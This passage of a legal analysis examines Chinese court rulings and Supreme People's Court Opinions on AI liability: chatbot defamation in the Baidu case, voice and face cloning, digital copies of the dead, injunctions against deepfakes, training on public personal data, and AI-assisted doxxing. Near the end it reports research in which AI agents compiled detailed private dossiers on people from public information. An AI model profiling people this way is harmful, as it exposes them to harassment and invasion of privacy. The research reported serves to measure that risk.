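A Nanjing case shows that a provider's liability can change greatly when a chatbot's false statement concerns a person's reputation. The Hangzhou ruling alone could suggest that providers rarely pay damages for hallucinations.

In September 2024 the lawyer Li Xiaoliang searched for his name on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. Its "AI smart answer" showed a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe next to a statement that he had been sentenced to three years in prison for causing an explosion. He sued for more than 450,000 yuan. According to Legal Daily, he also asked for an apology to be displayed at the top of Baidu's home page for eight months.

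Baidu argued that hallucinations were unforeseeable at that stage of the technology and that the principle of technological neutrality should protect it. It also blamed the prompt, which had asked how many years Li was sentenced to. Li replied that he had clicked on searches that Baidu itself suggested, according to 网易's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a news report on the dispute. If so, it would be hard to accuse him of inducing the output.

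The trial court found Baidu at fault, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment. 清河门宣传's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), a repost of the court newspaper's report, gives the reasoning. A traditional search engine collects information from elsewhere, but Baidu's system combined text and a photograph into new content and displayed it publicly. A company that does this has a higher duty to review content and prevent risk. The court did not hold Baidu liable for the search suggestions, even though they had linked Li's name to prison.

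Accounts differ on where the falsehood came from. The court newspaper says that the AI invented the sentence and that no such judgment existed. 网易 reports that the answer linked to an item whose title described it as a criminal judgment against a Li Xiaoliang for an explosion, and that Baidu said the system had wrongly matched the lawyer's photograph to a source about someone with the same name. If Baidu was right, it could have taken the fairly simple precaution of having the system leave out the photograph unless it had confirmed that the person pictured was the person convicted.

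The facts of the two cases help reconcile their different outcomes. Liang was a user who had seen warnings that answers might be wrong, and he could not prove the economic loss he claimed. A warning to users gives much less protection to someone like Li, whose reputation depends on what other people read about him. Li's claim for money also failed, because he produced no evidence of lost income or other damage. Baidu had already deleted the answer, so the court ordered only a written apology.

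Baidu missed the ten-day deadline, and 网易 reported on 22 September 2026 that Li had received the apology only after asking the court to enforce the judgment. Baidu had applied for a retrial. Its AI service had also stopped answering questions about Li, who objected that this deprived him and others with the same name of a normal search service. Blocking a name effectively stops a falsehood, but it also removes true information, and Article 7 does not specify how broad a block may be.

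The Nanjing judges decided the case without Article 7, but the order of events could matter if a similar case arose now. According to the court newspaper, Li found the AI answer first and complained afterwards. But 网易, citing the judgment, dates his lawyer's letter to 27 September 2024 and the false answer to 30 September. On those dates, the letter could have complained about search suggestions but not about the AI answer. A provider in Baidu's position could therefore argue that it received no proper notice before the answer appeared. Li could reply that the letter's warning about false links between his name and a criminal record was enough to make the next falsehood foreseeable.

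### Protecting the industry and restraining it

According to Zhao, the Supreme People's Court said it chose fault liability partly because heavier liability could discourage innovation while AI is at an early stage.

The judicial committee that approved the Opinions wanted judges to restrain companies from pursuing profit at other people's expense, and said that companies must not take the profits without the responsibility, according to People's Court Daily. It pointed to Article 1197 of the Civil Code, often called the red-flag rule, which makes a platform liable if it knows or should know of a user's infringement and does nothing, even if it has received no notice. The committee said that courts may apply the article to AI companies that ignore obvious infringements.

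This would help Ms Lin if the company's testers had found in September that the chatbot was inventing convictions for small-business owners. The company should then have acted before she complained, and she could seek compensation for the family that left on 12 October. But the red-flag rule does not appear in the Opinions. The drafters discussed it in a separate article on how to interpret them, so a judge who reads only the Opinions' 24 articles will find the protection for providers more easily than its limit. Article 1197 also concerns infringement by users, so applying it to a system's own output requires a second analogy.

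The Nanjing court tried to serve both aims in its ruling. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes the ruling as a sign that Chinese courts will hold providers accountable without imposing strict liability. Chen Kun, a law professor at Nanjing University quoted in Legal Daily, welcomes the absence of high damages because it leaves companies room to make mistakes and improve. But an order to write one letter gives a large company little financial reason to improve. To influence how companies behave, judges will need to award compensation when victims can prove a loss, and victims will need to keep better records than Li did.

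### Proving fault in an opaque system

Victims who must prove fault rarely know how the model works and may have only a screenshot, while the provider holds the parameters, training logs and operating records. Sun says the Opinions address this through the rules on evidence. A court can collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot obtain, and if a company withholds electronic data without good reason, the court can accept the other side's account of what the data would show. Cheng Zijiao calls unequal access to evidence the biggest difficulty in AI disputes and thinks the rule's value depends on how firmly courts enforce it. The rule also requires claimants to know which records to ask for.

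Article 7 is probably more useful to an ordinary victim. Ms Lin can prove from her own phone, without an expert to explain the model, that she sent a notice on 19 October and that the chatbot was still repeating the story on 30 October. For harm that occurred before her notice, however, she has to rely on Article 3 or the red-flag rule.

Another answer is to reverse the burden of proof. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* for presuming fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about someone. The Personal Information Protection Law already presumes fault when a processor infringes a person's rights in their information, and Article 3 of the Opinions preserves statutory presumptions. A defamed person could try to argue that the false answer was unlawful processing of personal information, so that the company would have to explain what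 precautions it took. The Opinions leave this route open without endorsing it. If courts accept it widely, fault liability will no longer be the practical default for false statements about individuals.

So far, though, proof of loss has been a bigger obstacle than the opacity of the models. Liang could not show that he had missed an application, and Li could not show lost income. Baidu's records might have shown how many people saw the answer about Li, but he would still have needed evidence connecting it to a lost client.

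Another objection is that a notice comes after the harm. The first parent has already left before Ms Lin knows about the story, and some victims of false statements in private chats will never find out. Duties that apply before any complaint have to address this problem. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues in 清河门宣传 that a company offering public AI answers should foresee the danger in statements about criminal records and build in filters, fact checks and quick correction. Other experts in Legal Daily propose that systems state such facts only from an authoritative database or after checking several sources. A victim who learns of the danger in time can also ask for an injunction.

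The most important question Article 7 leaves open is whether it allows for such duties. Xu explained the Nanjing result by saying that the platform safe harbour, which protects a platform until it receives a notice, could not cover content that Baidu's system had created. Three months later the Supreme People's Court applied that safe harbour to AI providers by analogy. Providers will now argue that they are not liable until someone complains. However, Article 7 does not make notice the only way to establish liability, and under Article 3 judges are to examine preventive measures, which would matter much less if a company could wait for complaints. The better reading is that a provider can be liable before notice if it failed to take a reasonable precaution against a serious and foreseeable falsehood, though a lower court could decide otherwise.

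### The European comparison

The European Union, by contrast, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, a company that supplies software commercially can be liable for a defect without fault. The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. It can also presume a defect or causal link that seems likely but is excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

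The difference is smaller than it first appears for false statements by chatbots, because the Directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely economic loss or damage to reputation. It would therefore not cover Liang's missed application or Li's lost business, and Liang and Li would have to rely on the national law of a member state.

The two systems could produce different results for a patient who takes a dangerous dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. In Europe the patient could argue that defective software caused the injury. The company would reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong, since the Directive's preamble says that information as such is not a product. In China the patient would have to prove that someone was at fault, unless a court departed from the Hangzhou reasoning and treated the chatbot as a product.

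## Cloned faces, cloned voices and digital copies of the dead

### The Beijing voice case

A voice actor surnamed Yin made recordings for a cultural media company, which owned the copyright in them. The company gave the audio to a software company, which used one of the recordings to build a text-to-speech product that could read any text in Yin's voice. The operator of a dubbing app obtained the product through a reseller and offered the voice to its users. Yin later came across the voice in online audiobooks and traced it to the app, according to China Daily's *AI generated voice mimicry infringes on rights*.

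Yin sued five companies for 600,000 yuan (roughly $84,000) in the Beijing Internet Court, which ruled on 23 April 2024. The outcome for each company appears in an English case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and in the court's collection, *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025).

| Defendant | Part in the chain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural media company | Supplied the recordings | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan |
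| Software company | Built and sold the AI voice | Jointly liable for 250,000 yuan; had to apologise |
| App operator | Offered the voice to its users | Had to apologise; nothing to pay |
| Cloud platform | Hosted the sale of the product | Nothing to pay |
| Reseller | Bought the product for the app operator | Nothing to pay |

The two companies that had to pay argued that they had permission, but the court held that copyright in a recording does not include the right to let someone else clone the speaker's voice. The app operator had also infringed Yin's rights, but it owed no compensation because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to believe that the seller was authorised. It still had to apologise. On this reasoning, a defendant owes compensation only if it was at fault, but it may have to apologise even if it acted in good faith.

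Neither side appealed, and the Supreme People's Court named the judgment a typical case in May 2025, as reported in China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025). Article 4 of the Opinions lists the same three features the Beijing judges used to compare the voices: timbre, intonation and pronunciation style.

Marks & Clerk's *China new ruling on non infringement of personality rights by AI voice* says companies need specific and explicit permission before they clone a voice commercially. Article 1021 of the Civil Code requires judges to interpret disputed terms in a likeness licence in favour of the person portrayed, and Article 1023 extends the rules on likeness to voices. An old contract that lets a studio use recordings "for any purpose" would probably not cover a clone.

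### Three claims for the living

Article 4 sets out three claims that a living person can bring, each based on a personality right already in the Civil Code.

| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Right in the Civil Code | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital likeness | Without consent, the defendant used AI on the claimant's name, face or similar features to generate a recognisable figure, and used or published it | Name (Articles 1012 and 1014); likeness (Articles 1018 and 1019) | Those in statutes, mainly Articles 999 and 1020 of the Code |
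| Cloned voice | Without consent, the defendant used the claimant's voice as training material and generated a recognisable imitation | Voice (Article 1023) | The same ones, by analogy |
| Damage to reputation | The defendant made a recognisable digital figure or voice misbehave or say something false, and this lowered someone's standing | Reputation (Article 1024) | None in Article 4, but the Code has its own limits, such as Article 1025 on news reporting |

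Article 1020 of the Code lists the purposes for which a person may use someone's likeness without consent, including private study and art appreciation, classroom teaching, unavoidable use in news reporting, the work of state bodies, and protecting the public interest or the person portrayed. For example, the police would not need anyone's consent to use AI to age a photograph of a child who went missing ten years ago.

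The likeness claim also covers digital characters that users build. In another case from the Beijing collection, a bookkeeping app let users create "AI companions", and many based theirs on a celebrity surnamed He. They uploaded photographs and chose the character's relationship to them, such as girlfriend or mother. The company's algorithm recommended the character to other users and supplied it with flirtatious lines that users had written. The court held that the company had infringed He's name, likeness and dignity. The company was liable for the content because it had designed the system that encouraged users to create it. A company like this could not safely rely on the notice rule in Article 7 and wait for a complaint.

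The voice claim covers only cases where the claimant's voice was used as training material. Some tools can copy a voice from a short sample that the user supplies with the request, without training the model on it. A judge would probably still treat the sample as training material, since the result for the speaker is the same. A company that hired a human mimic and trained its model on the mimic's voice would have a better defence under Article 4. The person imitated would then have to rely on Article 1023 directly.

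A company can be liable for a clone that somebody else made. In July 2025 the Beijing Internet Court ordered a seller of parenting books to apologise to a well-known education expert surnamed Li and pay 120,000 yuan, according to China National Radio's *网络暴力、AI仿冒带货怎么判？* (2026). An influencer hired by the seller had combined clips of Li's lectures with an AI imitation of Li's voice, and viewers could click through to the seller's shop. The seller had never checked whether Li had agreed, although anyone who watched the advertisements could see that they relied on a famous person. The app operator in Yin's case, by contrast, paid nothing because it had little reason to be suspicious. Buyers misled by such an advertisement have separate claims under consumer law.

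Two people can have a reputation claim over the same clone. Suppose someone clones a dentist's face and voice and has the clone falsely say that a rival reuses needles. Both can sue, the dentist over the clone and the rival over the false statement. The rival's claim would be just as strong if the dentist had agreed to be cloned.

### What makes a copy recognisable

Article 4 requires the copy to be recognisable but does not specify who has to recognise it. In Yin's case, the Beijing judges considered it enough if the general public, or people in the relevant field, could connect the voice with the speaker. This helps people who are not famous, such as a narrator whose voice may be familiar only to regular audiobook listeners. The judges compared the two voices in the courtroom and found them highly consistent. Yin's case was also helped by the software company's use of only one person's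 voice, because a voice blended from hundreds of speakers would be much harder to trace to any of them. Marks & Clerk also report a later ruling on an AI voice that found no infringement.

For pictures, the court has accepted recognition by a much smaller audience. A person surnamed Cheng belonged to a WeChat group for photographers, and another member, Sun, used AI to turn Cheng's profile photograph into a cartoon in revealing clothes. The court held that it was enough that members of the group could recognize Cheng from the face shape, the pose and the conversation around the picture, even if strangers might not have.

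By contrast, the court rejected a likeness claim by a video blogger surnamed Liao, who had many followers. A company had turned Liao's videos into face-swap templates so that paying customers could insert their own faces. The templates kept Liao's make-up, hairstyle, costumes, movements and lighting but showed a different face. The court held that a likeness centres on the face, although it can include a distinctive body part or gesture, and that most viewers would see somebody else. However, Liao won an apology and compensation because the company had processed personal information without consent when it analysed footage of Liao's face to make the templates.

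This reasoning could matter in cases involving pornographic deepfakes, which usually put one person's face on another's body. The person whose face appears has a clear likeness claim. The performer whose body appears probably has no likeness claim unless viewers can identify a tattoo or something equally distinctive. The performer could still try the argument that worked for Liao.

### A likeness that nobody else has seen

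Suppose a man uses an app to make nude images of a colleague and keeps them on his laptop, where she finds them. Under the official text of Article 4, a likeness claim requires the defendant to have generated the figure and to "use, publish" it. The comma could mean "and" or "or". "Or" is the better reading, because Article 1019 of the Code lists making, using and publishing a likeness as separate wrongs. Even then, Article 4 does not seem to cover someone who only makes an image.

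The colleague can still sue, because Article 1019 forbids making a person's likeness without consent, and guidance from the Supreme People's Court cannot remove a statutory right. She could demand that he delete the images. Compensation would be less certain, since Article 1183 of the Code allows damages for emotional distress only if it is serious.

If he had sent the images only to her, she could also rely on the ruling in Cheng's case. After Cheng objected several times, Sun sent more pictures by private message, including some of the figure with wooden legs or three arms. The court held that these messages violated Cheng's dignity, which the Code protects in addition to the specific rights in name, likeness and reputation.

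The voice claim does not require use or publication. The wording of Article 4 therefore covers a hobbyist who clones a newsreader's voice and never plays it to anyone, but not one who generates the newsreader's face and never shows it to anyone. The drafters may not have intended this difference. A judge could reduce it by applying the exceptions for private study and art appreciation to voices.

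### Recreating the dead

A dead person has no personality rights to enforce in court, so the Civil Code gives the claim to relatives. Under Article 994, the spouse, children and parents can sue over harm to the dead person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. Other close relatives, including siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, can sue only if there is no surviving spouse, child or parent. Friends, managers and even long-term unmarried partners have no claim.

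Article 4 applies this rule to anyone who uses AI to make or use a digital figure of a dead person without authorisation, if this harms the person's name, likeness or reputation. Fang Jianzhong mentions people who "revive" the dead to sell goods. If a tea company put a dead film actor in its advertisements without permission, the actor's widow or any of the children could sue.

Relatives can base a claim on the making of the figure alone, unlike living people claiming over their likeness, but they must also show harm. A woman might ask a company to build a talking copy of her father from his photographs and voice messages, and her brother might object. If she keeps the copy on her own phone and it behaves as their father did, the brother would struggle to show that it has damaged their father's likeness or reputation. His case would be much stronger if she published it or if the company used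 it as a demonstration for customers.

The Opinions do not specify whose authorisation counts. Consent given in life should count, because an actor who signed a contract for a posthumous film has authorised it in the ordinary sense of the word. The Personal Information Protection Law supports this reading, since its Article 49 lets close relatives access, correct or delete a dead person's data unless that person had arranged otherwise. But consent to a film would not cover a pornographic version. Article 4 of the Opinions also forbids uses of the dead that offend public order and good morals, and relatives could still sue over damage to the actor's reputation.

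An actor's refusal to be copied is harder to enforce after death. If the actor had always refused and the widow sells the rights anyway, only the other relatives could object, and they may be sharing the money. If the children do object, the judge has to decide whether one relative's consent binds the rest. Article 994 doesn't settle this, but it lets each relative bring a claim, so a careful company would get everyone's signature.

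Regulators may provide an answer before the courts do. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan Zhichao, Wang Yuting, Hong Danmin and colleagues, 2026) describes draft measures on "digital virtual humans" that China's internet regulator opened for public comment in early 2026. Such rules could specify whose permission companies need before they build a copy, whereas a court usually considers the matter only after a family is in dispute.

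### Stopping a sexual deepfake before trial

A judgment a year later is of limited use to someone whose face is in a pornographic video, so Article 8 of the Opinions explains how courts should use the personality-rights injunction, an order to stop an infringement before a full trial. Shen Weixing points out that the Civil Code already provided for this order. Article 997 makes it available against someone who is infringing a personality right or is about to.

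Si Yanli, the deputy head of the court's Research Office, gave the example of a person whose face is used in a deepfake to spread sexual lies. According to Liu Yan, Si said the victim must have evidence of the deepfake and show that the harm would be hard to repair without prompt action. A court can then order the user to stop, and can order online platforms and AI providers to take necessary measures to keep the harm from growing.

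Suppose an accountant finds such a video of herself on a platform, posted under her real name by an anonymous account. She could bring the court screenshots, the web address and the holiday photograph that her face came from. The judge could order the account holder to delete the video and post no more of them. The judge could also order the platform to remove the copies and block new uploads, and the company behind the face-swap app to stop generating images of her. The orders to the two companies would help her most, because she doesn't know who the account holder is.

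These orders also go further than the wording of the Code. Article 997 allows an order against the person committing the infringement, and a platform that has just learned of a video has arguably not committed any infringement. Article 8 removes this doubt for the lower courts, much as Article 7 extended the notice rule. According to Fang Jianzhong, a victim can ask for an order against a platform before filing a lawsuit.

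Judges have found it difficult to decide when harm is "hard to repair". The Supreme People's Court gave them some guidance on 16 September 2026, when it published an injunction from the Changchun New Area People's Court in north-east China as a typical case. Two video bloggers with a combined following of more than 20 million had accused a third blogger, Li, of breaking up a relationship and had urged their fans to attack Li online. Some of Li's business partners cancelled their contracts. Li sued in October 2023 and, as the abuse continued, applied for an injunction in March 2024. The Changchun court ordered the two bloggers to stop for six months and warned that they could be fined or detained if they disobeyed.

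The Supreme People's Court's commentary on the case, carried by China National Radio, divides the judge's decision into three parts. To decide whether the matter is urgent, the judge considers how the defendant is acting and how fast and how far the material is spreading. To decide whether the harm is hard to repair, the judge considers the right at stake, the kind of conduct and whether money could make up for the harm later. The judge then chooses an order that goes no further than necessary. The accountant would have a strong case on the first two points, since strangers can keep copying a sexual video and money can't undo their having seen it.

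A court can order only what is necessary to protect her. Removing the video and blocking identical uploads is clearly proportionate, but closing the face-swap app for everyone would not be, because thousands of people use it harmlessly. An order to stop the app from processing her face falls somewhere in between. It would protect her better than deleting a single file, but the company might have to find hers by scanning every face its customers upload.

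People's Court Daily reports that the drafters included Article 8 because victims face hidden infringers, a lack of complaint channels and high legal costs. An injunction saves time, but it doesn't remove these problems. The accountant still has to collect evidence and go to court. If the order lasts six months, she may have to go back to court for another.

The Changchun case involved no AI and began long before the Opinions. The judgment over the parenting books, which came out in the same group of typical cases, also predates the Opinions. So neither case shows how a judge applies Article 4 or Article 8, although both show what the Supreme People's Court wants other courts to copy.

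### News, parody and satire

Article 4 has no exception for journalism or humour, so a defendant has to find one in a statute. The Civil Code gives journalists fairly broad protection. Article 999 allows reasonable use of a person's name and likeness in news reporting that serves the public interest, and Article 1020 allows use that is unavoidable in news reporting. A television station that shows part of a deepfake to warn viewers about it should be safe. A station that generates a minister's face to re-enact a private meeting would have a weaker defence, because it could have used an actor or a narrator.

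The Code has no comparable exception for parody. Article 1019 even forbids infringing a person's likeness by vilifying it, and satire usually makes people look ridiculous. Suppose a comedian publishes a video, labelled as AI-generated, of a property developer dancing on the roof of an unfinished tower. The developer is recognisable and has not consented, so on its face the likeness claim succeeds. The label doesn't help, because it isn't a substitute for the developer's consent.

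The comedian has a better answer to the reputation claim. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2026) argues that false AI output lowers someone's standing only if people believe it. He is writing about the liability of AI providers, but the argument also fits satire, since nobody would think the developer had really danced on a roof. But Cheng's case shows that people can think less of someone because of an image they know is fake. The court found that Sun had damaged Cheng's reputation because the picture led others to talk about Cheng in a vulgar way, even though the members of the photography group can hardly have mistaken a cartoon for a photograph.

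Judges can still treat the developer differently from Cheng, because Article 998 of the Code requires them to consider both parties' occupations and the purpose, manner and consequences of the act. A joke about a powerful businessman's unfinished flats serves a public purpose, unlike a sexualised picture of a private person. But the Opinions do not mention Article 998 in this context, so a comedian cannot rely on every judge to give it the same weight.

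Satire can also fail as a defence in countries with stronger protection for speech. In August 2025 a regional court in Berlin ruled for a voice actor whose voice a YouTube creator had cloned. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the court held that neither satire nor freedom of art or speech justified the use. Such a ruling doesn't stop satirists from mocking someone without using that person's actual voice.

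Article 8 adds to the comedian's risk because the developer could ask for an injunction as soon as the video appears, and the judge would have to decide before hearing the full defence. If the comedian won at trial a year later, the video could go back online, but the joke would no longer be topical.

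## Personal data: training on public information and AI-assisted doxxing

A company that trains a language model usually has no interest in any particular person, but its training data will include names, jobs, illnesses and family quarrels that people have written about online. Article 6 of the Opinions sets out when the company needs the consent of the people whose information it uses. Article 5 covers the deliberate use of AI tools to uncover a stranger's secrets from publicly available information.

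Article 6 is based mainly on the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. That law puts duties on "handlers", the organisations and people who decide why and how to process information about others.

### When a company can train on public posts

Under Article 6, courts will generally find no infringement when a company trains a chatbot on a person's public posts, provided the person's information was lawfully public, the company kept within a reasonable scope and the person had not expressly refused. If the use has a major effect on the person's rights and interests, the company must get their consent as the law provides.

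Lawfully public information includes what people post about themselves and what others publish with a legal basis, such as the names of a company's directors in an official register. It does not include a leaked hospital database, even if anyone can download it. A post about a cousin's divorce is harder to classify, because the person who wrote it may have had no right to publish the information, and a company that copies a billion pages has no practical way to check.

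To decide what is reasonable, the judge first considers the purpose and whether the model needed the information for its task. A translation model needs ordinary sentences but not the phone numbers in them. The judge also considers how sensitive the information is and what its use could do to the person. Finally, the judge considers the setting in which people published the information and the uses they could have expected.

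*最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*, by the lawyer You Yunting (2026), summarises the court's own explanation of these factors. If a platform told its users that it would not train AI on their posts and then did, it may have gone beyond the reasonable scope. You Yunting infers that a platform that warned its users is in a stronger position.

Much of Article 6 repeats Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already let handlers process public information "within a reasonable scope" unless the person expressly refused, and required consent where the effect was major. The court has added the list of factors and, more importantly, applied the rule to training. Previously, a person who posted in 2012 could argue that training on old posts was always unreasonable because nobody expected chatbots then. She can still argue this about her own posts, but a judge who follows Article 6 will not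 accept it as a general rule. The court's reason, according to You, was that asking everyone for consent would face huge technical and commercial obstacles.

You describes the article as an opening for AI companies, but People's Court Daily reports that one member of the judicial committee wanted it to make companies and courts more careful with personal information. You's description fits the starting point better, because the person who sues now begins at a disadvantage. Whether the article has the effect the committee member wanted will depend on how strictly judges apply the factors.

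### What the presumption of fault adds

Under Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a handler that infringes someone's rights in their information and causes harm must pay damages if it "cannot prove that it was not at fault". Article 3 of the Opinions keeps this presumption of fault, so the woman suing over her posts, unlike Liang in the Hangzhou chatbot case, does not have to show that the company was careless.

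The presumption covers only fault, so it helps her less than it seems to. She still has to prove that the company used her information, that this infringed her rights and that she suffered harm. Article 6 applies to the question of infringement. If the judge decides that the company stayed within a reasonable scope, there is no infringement and the judge does not consider fault.

The presumption will therefore matter most for companies that Article 6 does not protect. For example, if a company bought a dataset from a broker and trained on it without noticing that it contained leaked medical records, the company would have to prove that it had checked the data properly. An assurance from the broker would probably not be enough.

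The hardest step for an ordinary person may be the first, proving that her posts were in the training data. She cannot tell unless the chatbot repeats a distinctive sentence. The Opinions require developers who deny copyright infringement to produce evidence about their data, but Article 6 contains no such duty. It also leaves open who must prove that the scope was reasonable. It would be fairer to put that burden on the company, since it has the records and is relying on an exception to the consent requirement.

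Zhang Xinbao (2024), in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, proposes that a company should be able to rebut the presumption of fault by proving that it met the regulators' requirements. The Opinions do not adopt this defence. If judges accepted it, the presumption would mainly help people whose information went to companies that had also broken the regulators' rules.

Article 69 is more generous on damages. The judge can base them on the person's loss or the company's gain, and sets an amount that suits the circumstances if neither can be determined. Li Xiaoliang, who could not show lost income in his case against Baidu, might have done better under this rule, provided the court accepted that he had suffered some harm.

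### A work profile, a forum post and a holiday photograph

Suppose an engineer lists her name, employer and past jobs on a public careers site, and a company uses the page, along with millions of others, to train a general chatbot. This is probably lawful because she published the information for strangers to read, it is not sensitive, and the training affects her only slightly. You puts names, public CVs and information about people's work among the lower-risk material that companies can usually use without asking permission.

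However, the company would need the engineer's consent if it used the same profiles to build a tool that predicts which employees are about to resign, even though every fact on the page was public. Her employer might deny her a promotion because of the prediction, which is a major effect.

Suppose a man writes on an open forum for people with HIV about the side effects of his medicine. He mentions his home town and uses a username that he also uses elsewhere. The Personal Information Protection Law classifies health information as sensitive and requires separate consent for it, meaning consent to that particular use rather than to a long list of terms. The law does not expressly settle whether this requirement still applies once the person has made the information public. According to You, the court's explanation requires developers to take more care with health data that is already public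 and leaves judges to assess the risk in each case.

The man has a good argument that the company infringed his rights. He was writing for other patients, and a chatbot can learn about side effects without data that identifies him. The company would have a much better defence if it had removed the username and the town before training. Even then, somebody could find the original post by searching for an exact sentence, so a judge might decide that the data was not anonymous.

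The third example is a holiday photograph that shows a woman's face. On You's stricter reading, a face is biometric information and therefore sensitive, so a company always needs separate consent to train on it. On You's looser reading, an ordinary snapshot is sensitive only if someone uses it to identify her or in a way that harms her dignity. A company could then use her photograph to train an image generator on what faces look like in general, but it would need her consent to match her face to her name.

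You believes that the court prefers the looser reading but could not openly adopt it because the statute is so strict. He also doubts that the distinction works in practice. A model trained on millions of faces may easily be able to reproduce one of them by name, and the company may only be blocking the result. He mentions a leading Chinese video generator that generated likenesses of Hollywood stars on its first day and stopped the next day, after film companies protested. If he is right, judges need to examine what a finished model can do as well as the company's declared purpose.

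The ruling for the video blogger Liao partly supports the strict reading, because the company behind the face-swap templates needed consent even though the videos were public. But that company had picked out one recognisable person, and a developer that trains on millions of photographs will argue that it did not single anyone out.

### How to refuse without knowing

Article 6 protects people who have expressly refused, but most people don't know that a company has used their posts. To find out, they can use the Personal Information Protection Law to ask a handler for a copy of the information it holds about them, and they can sue if it rejects the request. The engineer could write to every large AI company in China. Some would reply that they do not organise training data by person. That is partly true, but a company can search its data for an unusual name or username. A search for a common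 name like Wang Wei would return thousands of people, and the company would have to ask for more information to find the right one.

The engineer could also refuse in advance by writing on her profile that nobody may use it to train AI. A judge should accept this express refusal if the company could reasonably have detected it. Many websites tell automated programs which pages not to copy, but those instructions reflect the wishes of the site's operator, and the engineer may have had no say in them. The Opinions do not settle whether either kind of notice counts as a refusal.

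A refusal made after training has limited effect. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and a judge would probably treat a late refusal the same way. The company would then have to leave the engineer's data out when training its next model but could keep the current one.

Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, also concludes that people can hardly control their public data once companies use it for machine learning. She wants developers to disclose their training data after they release a model, so that people can intervene. This seems the most promising answer, because a right to refuse is of little use to people who don't know their data was used. Even a general list of the websites a company had copied would let the HIV patient check whether his forum was included. China's internet regulator has also proposed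 rules for companies that handle large amounts of personal information. The measures reported in Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Raises the Stakes for Personal Data Protection* (2026), such as encryption and access controls, would limit the damage from a leak but would not let people know that a company had trained on their posts.

### What a court can order once the model exists

If the patient wins, the judge can easily order the company to delete his post from its stored training data and keep it out of future models. Removing the post's influence from the existing model is harder. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers slightly in response to each text, so no file inside the model contains his post. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" particular examples, but verifying that nothing remains is difficult. Retraining the model without the post would work, but the cost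 would be far out of proportion to one person's claim.

Under the Personal Information Protection Law, if information is technically hard to delete, the handler must stop processing it, except to store it and keep it secure. For a trained model, this rule could require too much or too little. If running the model counts as processing the patient's information, the company would have to shut down a chatbot that millions of people use; if it does not, the company can carry on as before. Article 6 does not resolve this, since it covers only whether the company is liable.

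A judge would probably choose something in between, such as an order to delete the stored post and block answers that reveal his illness. If the chatbot did reveal it, he could also use the notice procedure in Article 7. An order to delete a whole model is more plausible if the model was trained mainly on unlawful data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from its users' pictures. A Chinese judge could consider a similar order against a company that built a face-recognition product from scraped photographs.

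### When someone investigates a stranger

In China, people call doxxing "opening the box" (开盒). The attacker collects someone's personal information and posts it online, often so that others will harass them. Article 5 of the Opinions covers people who do this with AI.

Suppose a woman reviews restaurants under a pseudonym, and an angry reader gives an AI agent her username and the phone number she lists for business enquiries. The agent goes through her accounts and works out her real name and home address, and that she is having fertility treatment. If he did this to pry into her privacy, he infringes her rights as soon as he obtains the private information, even if he never tells anyone. Posting it in a group chat is a second form of infringement, and using it to disturb her private life, for example by calling her every night, is a third.

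The first two forms require private information, but the third is worded slightly more broadly and covers any information he obtained this way. He therefore could not defend the calls by pointing out that she had published the number herself. Article 5 is also stricter than Article 4's rule on digital likenesses, which seems to require that someone use or publish the fake image.

The purpose test protects people who research others for a legitimate reason. A journalist may use AI to compare an official's declared income with photographs of his villas, and a bank may check a borrower's business record. Purpose is hard to prove directly, so a judge will have to infer it from what the defendant asked the AI to find and did with the answer. An employer who asks an AI whether a job applicant is pregnant should not escape liability by saying that the purpose was recruitment, because the question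 was meant to find out something private.

Even if Article 5 did not apply to the employer, the applicant could rely on Article 1033 of the Civil Code, which forbids processing someone's private information without express consent or a legal basis and has no purpose test. She also usually doesn't need Article 5's presumption of fault, because a person who set out to pry acted deliberately.

### How public facts can add up to a private one

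Anyone could lawfully read each of the posts, so the restaurant reviewer's attacker may argue in his defence that he only read them more carefully than other people.

The Civil Code's definition of privacy partly resolves this because it protects private information that a person does not want others to know. The reviewer never published her address or her treatment, and the attacker learned them only by combining posts that each revealed little. Yicai's *被AI换脸、遭遇“网络开盒”怎么办？* (2026), a business news report on the Opinions, likewise says that people may read public information, but that this does not entitle them to use AI to combine it without limit in order to pry.

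Combining public information about someone used to take enough effort to protect most people. An experiment by researchers at ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and the AI evaluation group METR shows that much of that protection has gone. ifanr's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that an AI agent investigated about 140 volunteers and wrote a file on each, at a cost of roughly $100. The average file had 12,800 words and 12 photographs. In one test, the agent spent $16 to match the results of a private investigator who cost nearly $300.

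The 89 volunteers who read their whole file rated its accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. Four in five found at least one item shocking, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them. One volunteer learned that the agent had uncovered an affair by comparing the dates of two relationships, though neither set of dates was damaging by itself. People who volunteer for such an experiment may not be typical, but an attacker could also investigate people who would never have volunteered.

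Attackers may not need a specially built agent either. In a test for *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), researchers gave a commercial AI platform a person's name and asked for a profile. It returned a career history, partial phone numbers and email addresses, and places inferred from the person's workplace and publications.

Article 5 fits less well when the AI agent is wrong. If the agent concludes that the reviewer is having fertility treatment and she is not, the attacker has not obtained private information. She could still sue over the harassment, and over anything he published that damaged her reputation.

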